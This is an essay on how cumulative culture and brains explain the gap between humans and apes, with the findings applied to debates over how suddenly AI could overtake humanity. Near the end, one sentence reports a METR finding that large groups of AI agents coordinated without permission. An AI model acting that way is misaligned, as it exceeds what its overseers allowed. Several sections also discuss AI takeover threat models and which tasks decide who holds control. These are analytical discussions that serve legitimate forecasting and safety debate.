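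Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters decide who can learn from whom, but the results conflict. In 2013 Maxime Derex, who co-signed the reply, reported with colleagues that people in larger groups were better at keeping and improving designs for arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. But when a team led by Nicolas Fay had people make paper planes, flight distances improved over the generations when each person could look at one earlier maker's planes, but not those of two or four. A critic suggested that larger groups would have done better if people had known which makers to copy. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, call this plausible but want more evidence.

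Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that culture matters. The Polar Inuit are a better example, because the tools they lost and then regained are well documented, and the evidence that they needed those tools doesn't depend on a formula.

### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, studied what children do that lets skills build up. They gave a puzzle box to groups of capuchins, chimpanzees, and three- and four-year-old children. Its three stages were sliding a door, pressing a button to slide it further, and turning a dial to slide it further still. Each stage depended on the one before and released a better reward.

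Within two and a half hours, five of the eight groups of children included at least two who had reached the box's last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in more than 50. The children who got furthest had received the most help. Children told or showed one another what to do, copied one another, and often gave away the stickers they won. The chimpanzees and capuchins did hardly any of this and mostly used the box to get food for themselves.

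This looks like strong evidence that cooperation and teaching matter, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, including Dean and Kendal, made that comparison in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning* and found that children can reach the last stage without help. A single child could therefore solve the box, whereas cumulative culture is supposed to produce things that no individual could invent. Help may still make success more likely, but differences in individual ability or persistence could explain part of the gap between the species. According to Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner agreed that humans are much better at cumulative culture but didn't think the data showed that chimpanzees have none.

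Some researchers hold that apes do not really pass on skills through their traditions. *Do as I do*, from the University of St Andrews, describes their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which holds that each ape in a group works out the same behaviour for itself. If so, an ape could never acquire a skill it could not have invented alone, and skills could not build up over generations.

Van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups. To get food from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the following months 14 others learned to work the box.

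This counts against the strict form of the hypothesis, although three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee would ever have solved the problem. But humans had invented the solution, most of the chimpanzees never learned it, and the experiment didn't test whether they could improve on it. Van Leeuwen himself warned, in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, that this was only one study and that clear differences from humans remain. Humans readily copy actions that seem to serve no purpose, he said, while chimpanzees mostly don't. (They sometimes do. He and other colleagues reported in 2025, in *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics*, that chimpanzees learn some useless behaviour from one another.)

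Boyd and colleagues describe experiments on this difference in which an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some plainly unnecessary actions. Children copy all of the actions, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and get the reward more efficiently. But the Yandruwandha's method of preparing nardoo must also have seemed to include unnecessary steps, and with a food like that, copying everything is safer than copying only what makes sense.

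### Contact between chimpanzee groups

Wild chimpanzees don't pick up every useful technique their neighbours have. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* reports an experiment by Kathelijne Koops and colleagues, who gave one wild community nuts and suitable stones. The chimpanzees didn't crack the nuts, although a nearby community does so regularly.

Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for signs that techniques do sometimes spread and build up. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), they combined genetic data with records of how chimpanzees find food at 35 sites across Africa. They distinguished behaviour that needs no tool, behaviour that needs one simple tool, such as a wad of leaves for soaking up water, and behaviour that needs several tools in order. For example, some chimpanzees in the Congo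 region push a stout stick through hard soil to reach a termite nest, then fray the end of a thin stem into a brush and use it to fish out the termites.

Young female chimpanzees usually leave the group they were born in, and the DNA that groups share is a rough record of these moves. Groups with the same complex toolsets tended to have these genetic links, even when they lived far apart, and the pattern was weaker for simpler behaviour. Gunasekaram and colleagues conclude that contact between groups has let a few chimpanzee techniques build up, and that chimpanzee culture has stayed modest because contact is limited. This fits Henrich's view that the growth of culture depends mainly on how many individuals can learn from one another. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody observed migrating females teaching techniques, and related groups may also use the same tools because they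 have similar habitats or inherited tendencies.

Human foragers mix far more than chimpanzees do. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe hunter-gatherers who often move between camps, and live and cooperate with many unrelated people. They argue that this way of life gave people access to ideas from many camps, and that the mental abilities needed for teaching and accurate copying evolved within it.

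### Accumulating without limit

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that other animals also accumulate changes and pass them on accurately. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, starts her own garden with a piece of fungus from her mother's colony, and the ants and their crop have changed together over millions of years. Morgan and Feldman conclude that accumulation can't by itself explain human dominance. They think human culture differs because people can keep adding new kinds of thing to it, while other animals' traditions stay within a narrow range.

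They suspect that this comes from each person's ability to hold a long series of steps in mind, with smaller goals inside larger ones, and so to learn or plan almost any procedure. If they are right, the brain deserves part of the credit, though for a capacity that is useful mainly when there are other people's procedures to learn. Their claim is hard to test because we can only observe that human culture hasn't reached a limit so far.

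### Pinker's cognitive niche

The main rival to the cultural account gives individual reasoning a larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker, building on earlier work by John Tooby and Irven DeVore, argues that humans can invent a trap, a weapon or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime. Animals and plants protect themselves with speed, shells and poisons, which take many generations to evolve, so they can't keep up.

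Pinker thinks that reasoning about cause and effect evolved together with language and with cooperation between people who aren't relatives. Know-how is unusually worth sharing, because someone who explains how to make a trap still knows how to make it. Language makes sharing easy, and cooperation gives people a reason to do it. Each ability therefore made the others more useful, and asking which came first may be pointless. Pinker accepts that people build on one another's inventions, but in his account somebody has to think of the invention, try it and adjust it, and culture spreads the results.

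Boyd and colleagues answer that the two accounts make different predictions about what people understand. If Pinker is right, at least some of the people who use a technique should know why it works, whereas on their own account a useful practice can develop without anyone knowing. Their example is Fijian women who avoid certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding, when the toxins in many of these creatures are especially dangerous. The women all know the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they seem to have learned the taboos from respected women.

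There is also good evidence for the role of reasoning. In his later book *Rationality* (2021), Pinker describes San hunters in the Kalahari desert, who work out from faint tracks what an animal is, where it is heading and how tired it must be, and who argue with one another about the evidence. Both accounts may be right, but about different skills. A tracker who reasons badly fails to find the animal and learns of the mistake the same day, whereas a woman who eats the wrong fish may never connect it with the harm to her baby. Reasoning should therefore work well when mistakes show up quickly, and inherited rules should be more valuable when the effects of a mistake are hard to trace.

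Social learning may also need a certain amount of individual ability to get started. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model in which it takes hold only among agents of middling ability. Very limited agents behave too unreliably to be worth copying, and very capable ones hardly need to copy anyone. If the same is true of animals, some species may lack culture because their members have nothing worth learning from each other, even if they could learn it. The model's agents are simplified, so researchers would still have to test this prediction in real animals.

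## Dividing the credit between brains and culture

Pinker and Boyd disagree about how humans came to dominate other animals. People who worry about AI care about the answer because they want to know whether something similar could happen again. If most of the human advantage was a one-time gain from crossing a threshold such as language, a smarter machine wouldn't necessarily gain the same advantage over us. For roughly this reason, the writer Magnus Vinding holds that the human leap can't be repeated.

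### One-time gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, laid out both sides of this dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He expects an AI that can improve itself to do so very fast, and the gap between chimpanzees and humans is part of his evidence. He isn't neutral, then, but he presents the objections fairly.

Yudkowsky starts from the observation that humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Better brains are one possible explanation, but there are also many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate much better. Any credit given to population or communication can't also go to brains. He compares this to an investor whose stocks and bonds together returned 20 percent last year. The more the stocks earned, the less the bonds must have earned.

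One reply is that people can't invent science without both writing and human intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines devices that pass skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. The chimpanzees could then accumulate whatever they knew, but he thinks they would probably never understand linear algebra, "even in a million years". This reply weakens the investor comparison more than he acknowledges, because stocks earn money whether or not the investor owns bonds, whereas neither writing nor intelligence seems to produce much without the other.

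A sceptic can grant this and still point out that nobody could discover electricity and put it to use alone. Speech and writing let people build on the thoughts of strangers and of the dead. If no further inventions of that kind are possible, the big gain from human intelligence has already happened.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only just over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and badly, through years of talk and practice. An AI might copy itself and transfer its thoughts whole, like thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins". If perfect sharing is 100 percent, humans might be at 1 percent.

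The sceptic then replies that the first percent of sharing may matter most. Yudkowsky supposes that a civilisation's success depends on how much thinking its members can pool. A hundred million people who share nothing each have only one lifetime of thought to draw on, so they lose to a thousand people who share 1 percent and have ten. But if the thousand shared everything, they would have a thousand lifetimes, against a million for a hundred million people who share 1 percent, so a small group of perfect sharers would lose to humanity. A million perfect sharers, however, would match humanity. (Yudkowsky gives only the populations and percentages, and the lifetimes are the simplest way to fill in his example.)

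One of Yudkowsky's two answers to this draws on the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. If each neutron in a pile leads on average to slightly fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's pile doubled its output every two minutes with an average of only 1.0006. If ideas lead to more ideas in a similar way, a small loss in passing them on could determine whether knowledge grows at all, and the simple calculation about lifetimes would be misleading.

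His other answer is that the printing press and the industrial revolution seem to have brought much larger gains than speech or writing did. This is hard to explain if speech was the threshold and humans crossed it long ago.

The printing press is a good reason to doubt that accumulating knowledge produced gains only once. But printers in China were at work centuries before Gutenberg, and industry took off in Britain some three centuries after him, so the press can't have been enough by itself. Human brains didn't improve in the meantime, so the press suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can keep producing gains, but it doesn't support the idea that smarter minds would.

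### Whether humans can already think anything

The sceptic might propose a different threshold, the ability to think about anything. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) has a "General Intelligence Theorem", according to which minds that reach the human level can understand anything that can be understood, so nobody in the story ever builds a superintelligence. The idea resembles the Church-Turing thesis in computer science, under which any sufficiently flexible computer can calculate whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

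Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker than the argument from communication. Some people can't learn linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, she could use an endless paper tape to simulate by hand the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, who understood it very well, but she still wouldn't understand it herself. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same, yet nobody thinks mice are as capable as people. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology people can currently imagine seems to be within reach of human powers of abstraction. He doesn't think this is strong evidence, and it probably isn't, since people are unlikely to imagine a technology that depends on ideas they can't grasp.

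He then gives the sceptic's case that most of the human advantage comes from large numbers of people who share knowledge and are all above a sharp threshold of abstraction. Bigger brains or better thinking as such would then explain little of the advantage, so the sceptic concludes that we have no reason to expect an AI to outdo humans as humans outdo chimpanzees.

In reply, he observes that every gain is in a sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. He is quite willing to believe that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but less willing to believe that such a young species is "already 99% over a threshold rather than 10% or 0.03%", and he is extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds are in the past. Humans can't move onto faster hardware, rewrite their own code or carry out very long calculations without error, and he suspects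 that each of these abilities would be another threshold.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would need further gains of this kind, and Yudkowsky gives fair reasons to expect them. But he has no way to measure how far over a threshold anyone is, so "10%" and "0.03%" reflect an attitude more than an estimate. He admits that it is hard to confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain from growth records. His list of missing abilities is more useful because it is specific. Computers can already do most of the things on it, so the question is how much these abilities would add to a mind that also had the human ones.

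### What the growth of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky also argues from the fossil record that better thinking continued to give our ancestors an advantage. He takes the human brain to be about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is at the high end of the estimates, but he thinks most of the improvement came from changes in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if scaling up an ape-like ancestor's brain had been enough to make a human, it would probably have taken much less than five million years.

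He argues from the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20 percent of the body's supply. Energy that goes to the brain can't go to the immune system or to muscle, and over time natural selection should spread energy so that a little more of it would help about equally anywhere. Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the saving should go elsewhere. But brains grew, so each improvement in how they worked must have made a larger brain more worthwhile.

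Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

Yudkowsky concludes that both extra brain tissue and extra thinking brought benefits over this period, though he says the record barely shows how large they were. He also infers that the gains in intelligence didn't take a hundredfold increase in brain size, which is evidence against the view that each small step in ability must require vastly more computing power than the last.

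This seems right, but it doesn't help divide the credit. A larger brain may have been an advantage because there was more and more to learn. Henrich and others propose, in their "cultural brain hypothesis", that as stone tools, fire and food preparation became more complicated, people who learned these skills well had more surviving children. On that account, brains and culture drove each other, and the growth of the brain is evidence that both mattered.

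Yudkowsky acknowledges that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and that some living people have much bigger heads than others without trouble at birth. He infers that there hasn't been strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history. Human power has grown fastest in that period, which is awkward for anyone who credits brains alone.

### Chollet's civilisation

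François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence Brock cites, took the cultural side in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage.

Chollet argues that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools, science and other people. "Our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves," he writes. His evidence is that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few ideas to work with, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve the great open problems. From this he concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably do no better than a smart person. He also expects that no single AI could build one better than itself, because building a superhuman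 AI would take all of civilisation, not one individual.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a paper critical of Bostrom's argument, makes a related distinction between intelligence (an individual's cognitive capacity) and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. If humans rule apes through techne, comparing their brains leaves out much of the explanation.

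Yudkowsky objects that Chollet's reasoning would rule out things that have happened. A chimpanzee is also one part of a larger system, and the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could walk on the Moon. He thinks humans are too alike for von Neumann's limits to show the limits of minds in general. Human brains share the same basic design, with small differences in size and detail, so comparing von Neumann with his neighbours provides little evidence about a brain a hundred times larger that runs a million times faster.

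He also gives an example of a machine that succeeded without civilisation's help. Humans learn the board game Go from centuries of recorded games and from teachers. Even the most gifted person who had to work out the game alone would lose to a modern professional. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, practised against itself for three days, and then played far better than any human.

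This does refute the claim that no single system can overtake what a civilisation has accumulated. But AlphaGo Zero had the unusual advantage of playing millions of games in those three days, each of which ended with a clear winner. In effect, it accumulated its own knowledge very fast. A person working out how to prepare nardoo gets one ambiguous result every few weeks, and self-play wouldn't help. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the general ability to reason or do research, and he says that nobody has yet shown him one. How easily one can check whether one was right seems a reasonable candidate. That would put mathematics and programming on the same side as Go, and much of medicine on the other.

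Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, won in 1999 against thousands of people who discussed their moves online while four strong young players guided them. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine very inefficiently, because they have to communicate through slow speech and text, so a machine needn't match the brainpower of a thousand people to beat them. The game is decent evidence of that, but it doesn't show whether an individual can do without culture, since Kasparov had studied other people's games since childhood.

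Chollet and Yudkowsky make almost opposite guesses about how much brains limit AI research, and there is no evidence to settle the matter. Chollet claims that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster but who can't do new experiments in physics or biology, and he guesses that progress might speed up fifty times. That is far less than a thousand, so he does accept that much of the work isn't thinking.

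### Grace and the Manhattan Project

Grace puts a number on Chollet's idea. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, and adding von Neumann didn't drastically shorten the work. She argues that we therefore shouldn't expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons alone. She thinks people who expect this are confusing what a human can do with what a human society can do, and are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

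Grace also concludes that someone twice as smart as everyone else doesn't get technology twice as good, because she adds very little to the common stock of technology. She earns more and buys a larger share of the same technology everyone else uses.

The factor of a hundred thousand overstates how much thinking was involved, because most of the project's workers built and ran factories. A few thousand scientists and engineers would be a fairer comparison, and an AI running as thousands of copies might match them in number. Grace allows that a group of AI systems might together do what a large group of people can, and she argues mainly against the idea of a few somewhat superhuman machines taking over quickly.

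She also names an exception that could be important. In some fields the result depends on the best individual, and adding more people doesn't help. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and none can solve a 10, then humanity can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best human, but on that measure it would have overtaken the whole species. How much power a machine would get from this depends on how many of the tasks that determine who has control are like hard mathematics and how many are like building a factory.

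### Apes with human culture, humans without it

The Moon landing can't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, because humans have both. Researchers might be able to separate them by giving human culture to an ape, or by studying humans who have had to do without it.

In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tested how far a human upbringing could take an ape. They took in Gua, a chimpanzee seven and a half months old, and for nine months raised her with their son Donald, who was ten months old at the start. They dressed, fed and talked to the two in the same way. Gua was better than Donald at several practical tasks, such as eating with a spoon, and at first she responded correctly to more spoken phrases. By the end Donald had overtaken her. Gua never spoke a word, while Donald had picked up her bark for food.

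Washoe, another chimpanzee, had more time and an easier medium. In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner, psychologists at the University of Nevada, began raising her in American Sign Language, because chimpanzees' throats are badly suited to speech. In a little over four years she learned about 130 signs, and sometimes put two or three together. Later her adopted son Loulis learned several dozen signs from her and other chimpanzees, while the people around him avoided nearly all signing. So an ape can pass on part of human culture to another ape, though Loulis learned fewer signs than Washoe. Researchers dispute how much of this was language. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers.

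The most successful pupil was Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying, without much success, to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. Kanzi, an infant playing nearby, started to use the symbols himself. When he was eight, Savage-Rumbaugh's team gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he couldn't have heard them before. He carried out about 72 percent correctly, and a two-year-old girl about 66 percent. Kanzi also learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone to cut a cord and get at food. The archaeologists who taught him found his flakes cruder than those our ancestors made more than two and a half million years ago.

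Growing up in a human culture therefore made a real difference to these apes, but it didn't give them the full range of human abilities. Kanzi understood far more speech than any wild bonobo could. But he stayed near the level of a small child, while the girl soon passed it, and he never learned to read, count money or explain anything to another bonobo.

The evidence on the other half of the swap, human children raised without human culture, comes from accidents and crimes. Chollet claims that children who grow up in the wild become "effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language. The best-documented comparable case is Genie, a girl whom the California authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room since she was very small, and she had heard almost no speech. She later learned hundreds of words but very little grammar. It is hard to know how much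 of this was due to missing culture, because she had also suffered hunger, violence and isolation. Older stories of such children are also hard to interpret, because some of the children may have had disabilities before their families abandoned them.

Yudkowsky accepts that such children fare badly but denies Chollet's inference. The part of the brain that handles vision also develops badly in an animal raised in the dark, but the skill of seeing isn't stored in the light. The brain contains most of the machinery for sight and relies on light to set it up, because light was always there. Human children have always grown up among people, so evolution could let their brains rely on that too. The harm a child suffers without company therefore doesn't show how much information company would have given her.

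This is a sound point about reasoning and grammar, which may mostly need a trigger to develop, but it doesn't apply to knowledge such as how to make an Inuit parka. Burke and Wills had normal childhoods and plenty of language, but they starved because they lacked particular facts about a plant, which no one is born knowing.

A human without culture has little power, and an ape raised in human culture has little more. Hardly any serious writer credits brains alone, which would predict that the isolated human does well, or culture alone, which would predict that Gua does. The two cases suggest that the effects of brains and culture multiply, and a simple model can show how that affects the division of credit.

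### A model of stored knowledge

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose N people each add s units of knowledge to a common stock in every generation, where s stands for individual skill. Of the knowledge already there, they keep a share r and lose the rest. The stock grows until the loss in each generation equals what people add, and it settles at

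N × s / (1 − r)

In Henrich's formula, a skill improves or decays depending on how hard it is to copy. This formula treats all knowledge alike and tracks only how much of it people retain. The table gives the level at which knowledge per person settles.

| | Keep half (r = 0.5) | Keep 99 percent (r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Skill 4 | 8 | 400 |

Quadrupling skill gives 4 times as much knowledge. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.99 gives 50 times as much, because each generation loses 1 percent of its knowledge instead of 50 percent. When copying is already good, a small improvement in it can matter a lot. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo reports similar arithmetic from Lewis and Laland's work on cultural transmission. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 percent, a chain of people passing it on lasts twice as long on average.

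A species that goes from the top left of the table to the bottom right rises from 2 units to 400. If skill rises first, it adds 6 units and better keeping adds 392. If keeping improves first, it adds 98 and skill adds 300. Skill therefore gets either 1.5 percent or 75 percent of the credit, depending on which change we imagine happening first. We could avoid this by comparing multiples, with skill contributing a factor of 4 and keeping a factor of 50.

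That works only if skill and retaining knowledge are separate, and the evidence from apes suggests they aren't. Loulis's signs dwindled as they passed from one chimpanzee to another, and it takes a capable learner to copy a long procedure. So r, the share of knowledge people lose, should depend on their skill, s. If r is 0.5 / s², for example, people with skill 1 lose half, as before, those with skill 2 lose an eighth, and those with skill 4 lose about 3 percent. The settled stock becomes 2 × N × s³, so quadrupling skill now gives 64 times as much knowledge.

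Brains deserve all the credit in the sense that only skill changed. But it is also true that most of the gain came from keeping knowledge, which is culture's contribution. If people had gone on losing half of what they knew, the same rise in skill would have given them 4 times as much knowledge instead of 64 times. When asked whether heredity or upbringing contributes more to personality, the psychologist Donald Hebb reportedly asked in return which contributes more to the area of a rectangle, its length or its width.

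A better question is whether the gain can happen again, and in the model that depends on what limits r. Some losses have nothing to do with skill. The Polar Inuit, for example, lost their kayaks because of an epidemic and a burial custom. Suppose such losses keep r from rising above 0.97. Then the next quadrupling of skill, from 4 to 16, gives only about 4 times as much knowledge, because retention can't improve any further. This is the sceptic's one-time gain. But if a machine could raise the limit from 0.97 to 0.997, that alone would eventually give ten times as much knowledge, which is Yudkowsky's case for thinking that humans are barely over the threshold.

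The benefit of keeping more knowledge builds slowly. A group that starts with nothing and keeps 99 percent of its knowledge each generation takes about 69 generations to reach half its final stock, and one that keeps 99.9 percent takes about 690. A machine with a perfect memory would therefore gain little from it at first, unless it also added new knowledge quickly or its generations were very short.

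An important limitation of the model is that it assumes people add the same amount of knowledge however much they already know, whereas a chemist with a laboratory adds more than one without. If knowledge helps people find more knowledge, the stock may never level off, as the growth of the world economy suggests.

### What evolution was selecting for

Yudkowsky also uses the ape case to argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The human leap was very quick on an evolutionary timescale, so the corresponding step in AI might be quick too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, replied in a 2018 post, "Takeoff speeds", which Ngo quotes at length. Christiano accepts that the leap was sudden but denies that it is good evidence about machines.

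Christiano's explanation is that natural selection wasn't working on the abilities that made humans powerful. Making technology, doing science and adding to a culture do very little to help a chimpanzee leave offspring. Fairly simple changes may have existed that would have made chimpanzees much better at all of these, but they never spread because they brought no immediate benefit. Christiano adds that knowledge mostly benefits the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help with leaving offspring, they improved fast. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all the time, so he expects them to find such improvements as they go and usefulness to rise more smoothly.

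Scott Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a company that makes brilliant products but has never had a sales department. When it sets one up, its sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. The jump is so large because the company had gone without salespeople, whom a normal company would have hired at the start, but an onlooker might think it had suddenly become far more capable.

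In an online discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are "nearly useless because they're not general". Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal ever needed, and he argued that natural selection could hardly have trained a species in each of these separately. It shaped human brains for chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be able to do the rest. People still needed new ways of thinking, but these didn't require new brains, so they could spread much faster than genes. Yudkowsky grants that the path will look somewhat different when engineers aim for generality, but he doesn't see why it should lead through machines that are nearly as general as humans and have a modest share of their impact.

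The two explanations are less opposed than they sound, since both men think that small changes to an ape's brain opened up a very large range of abilities. They disagree about whether AI developers would find the equivalent changes early and gradually or late and all at once. A theory about apes can't settle that, because the answer depends on how good AI researchers are at noticing what their systems lack.

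Ngo estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He points out that researchers overlook things too, as when most of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. He also doubts that anyone would have predicted the value of cultural learning by looking at chimpanzees.

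A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps...* thought the 50 percent was far too low, because humans evolved from something like a chimpanzee and dozens of necessary mutations are very unlikely to have happened together. The commenter thought the real question was whether people would overlook such changes. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, later took a position close to Christiano's and argued that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

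Ngo also considers why other animals have so little culture. One possible explanation is that culture isn't much use to a species until its members are clever and sociable enough to copy accurately. A steady rise in ability would then make culture suddenly more valuable, even if selection kept favouring the same traits. Ngo gives this explanation a probability of 40 percent, and gives 45 percent to Christiano's kind of explanation, that selection never favoured cultural skills directly. He calls these estimates very rough. If the first explanation is correct, steady work on AI could also produce a jump, unless AI systems are already past that point.

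Alexander concludes that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry much weight as evidence in arguments about takeoff speed, and he teases Yudkowsky for warning against analogies while returning to this one. His conclusion seems fair, but Christiano's argument is about how suddenly AI would pull ahead, and it leaves open how far. Christiano defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling currently takes about 25 years. Even he gives a sudden takeoff a probability of about one third.

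## Whether AI has what gave humans their advantage

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI would pull ahead, but both assume that it could. Whether it can depends on how far it shares the advantages that put humans ahead of apes. The evidence on humans and apes suggests five: individual learning ability, faithful transmission of what others have learned, large numbers, cooperation, and tools with the energy to run them. Nearly all the current evidence about AI comes from large language models. Developers train these programs on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks.

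### Inheriting and copying knowledge

Developers can train one model on a large share of the world's written record, whereas a person takes about twenty years to learn a small part of what her society knows. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe such models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They mean this to deflate talk of intelligent machines. But Bostrom's account left open whether a machine would need its own long period of accumulation, and their description suggests that it can start from what humans have already accumulated.

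Learning from the written record mostly brings AI level with humanity, since people can read the same books. The record also leaves out much of what people know how to do. Amundsen learned to manage dog sleds by spending time with people who did it, and nobody has written down everything a good nurse or welder knows. A model's advantage is breadth. No person has read more than a small fraction of the record, so a model may connect a result in one field with a problem in another when no human knows both.

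AI differs most from humans in how exactly its skills can be copied. A trained model is a long list of numbers that a computer can duplicate without error, whereas Loulis picked up only some of Washoe's signs, and human apprentices also lose some of what they are taught. In Henrich's formula, perfect copying sets the loss α to zero, and average skill then rises in a group of any size as long as learners' results vary. But identical copies presumably vary less than people do, and improvements come from that variation. If one copy finds a better method, the others get it only if somebody passes them a note or trains the next model on it.

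Developers can run as many copies of a model as they have chips and electricity for, but running them costs money. OpenAI's researchers use agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. The median was up 62 percent on September, and the threshold for the heaviest tenth was up 105 percent.

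As for cooperation, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large groups of AI agents had coordinated without permission. Agents can exchange text much faster than people can talk, but they still mostly use words, so they are not yet like Yudkowsky's telepathic Einsteins.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI ability in human terms using what it calls the time horizon. People do a large set of software tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. Its 80 percent time horizon is shorter, because it requires more reliable success. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) traces the 80 percent figure from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early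 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. An AI can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early doublings probably made progress look faster than it was. By the same reasoning, the doublings since 30 minutes represent more improvement than the ones just before.

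All of this concerns tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds longer and more open-ended work. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

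The likely reason is that developers train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and much less well when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction. Go and the preparation of nardoo differed in the same way. So the unevenness may last for some time. That would matter a lot for version C, the claim that whoever is better at the tasks used to keep control has control, because strategy and persuasion look more like choosing a research direction than like Go.

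Companies have started to publish how well AI agents do their own staff's work. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring the training of a model, 35 percent for launching it, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, though the company also stresses that humans remain central to the work.

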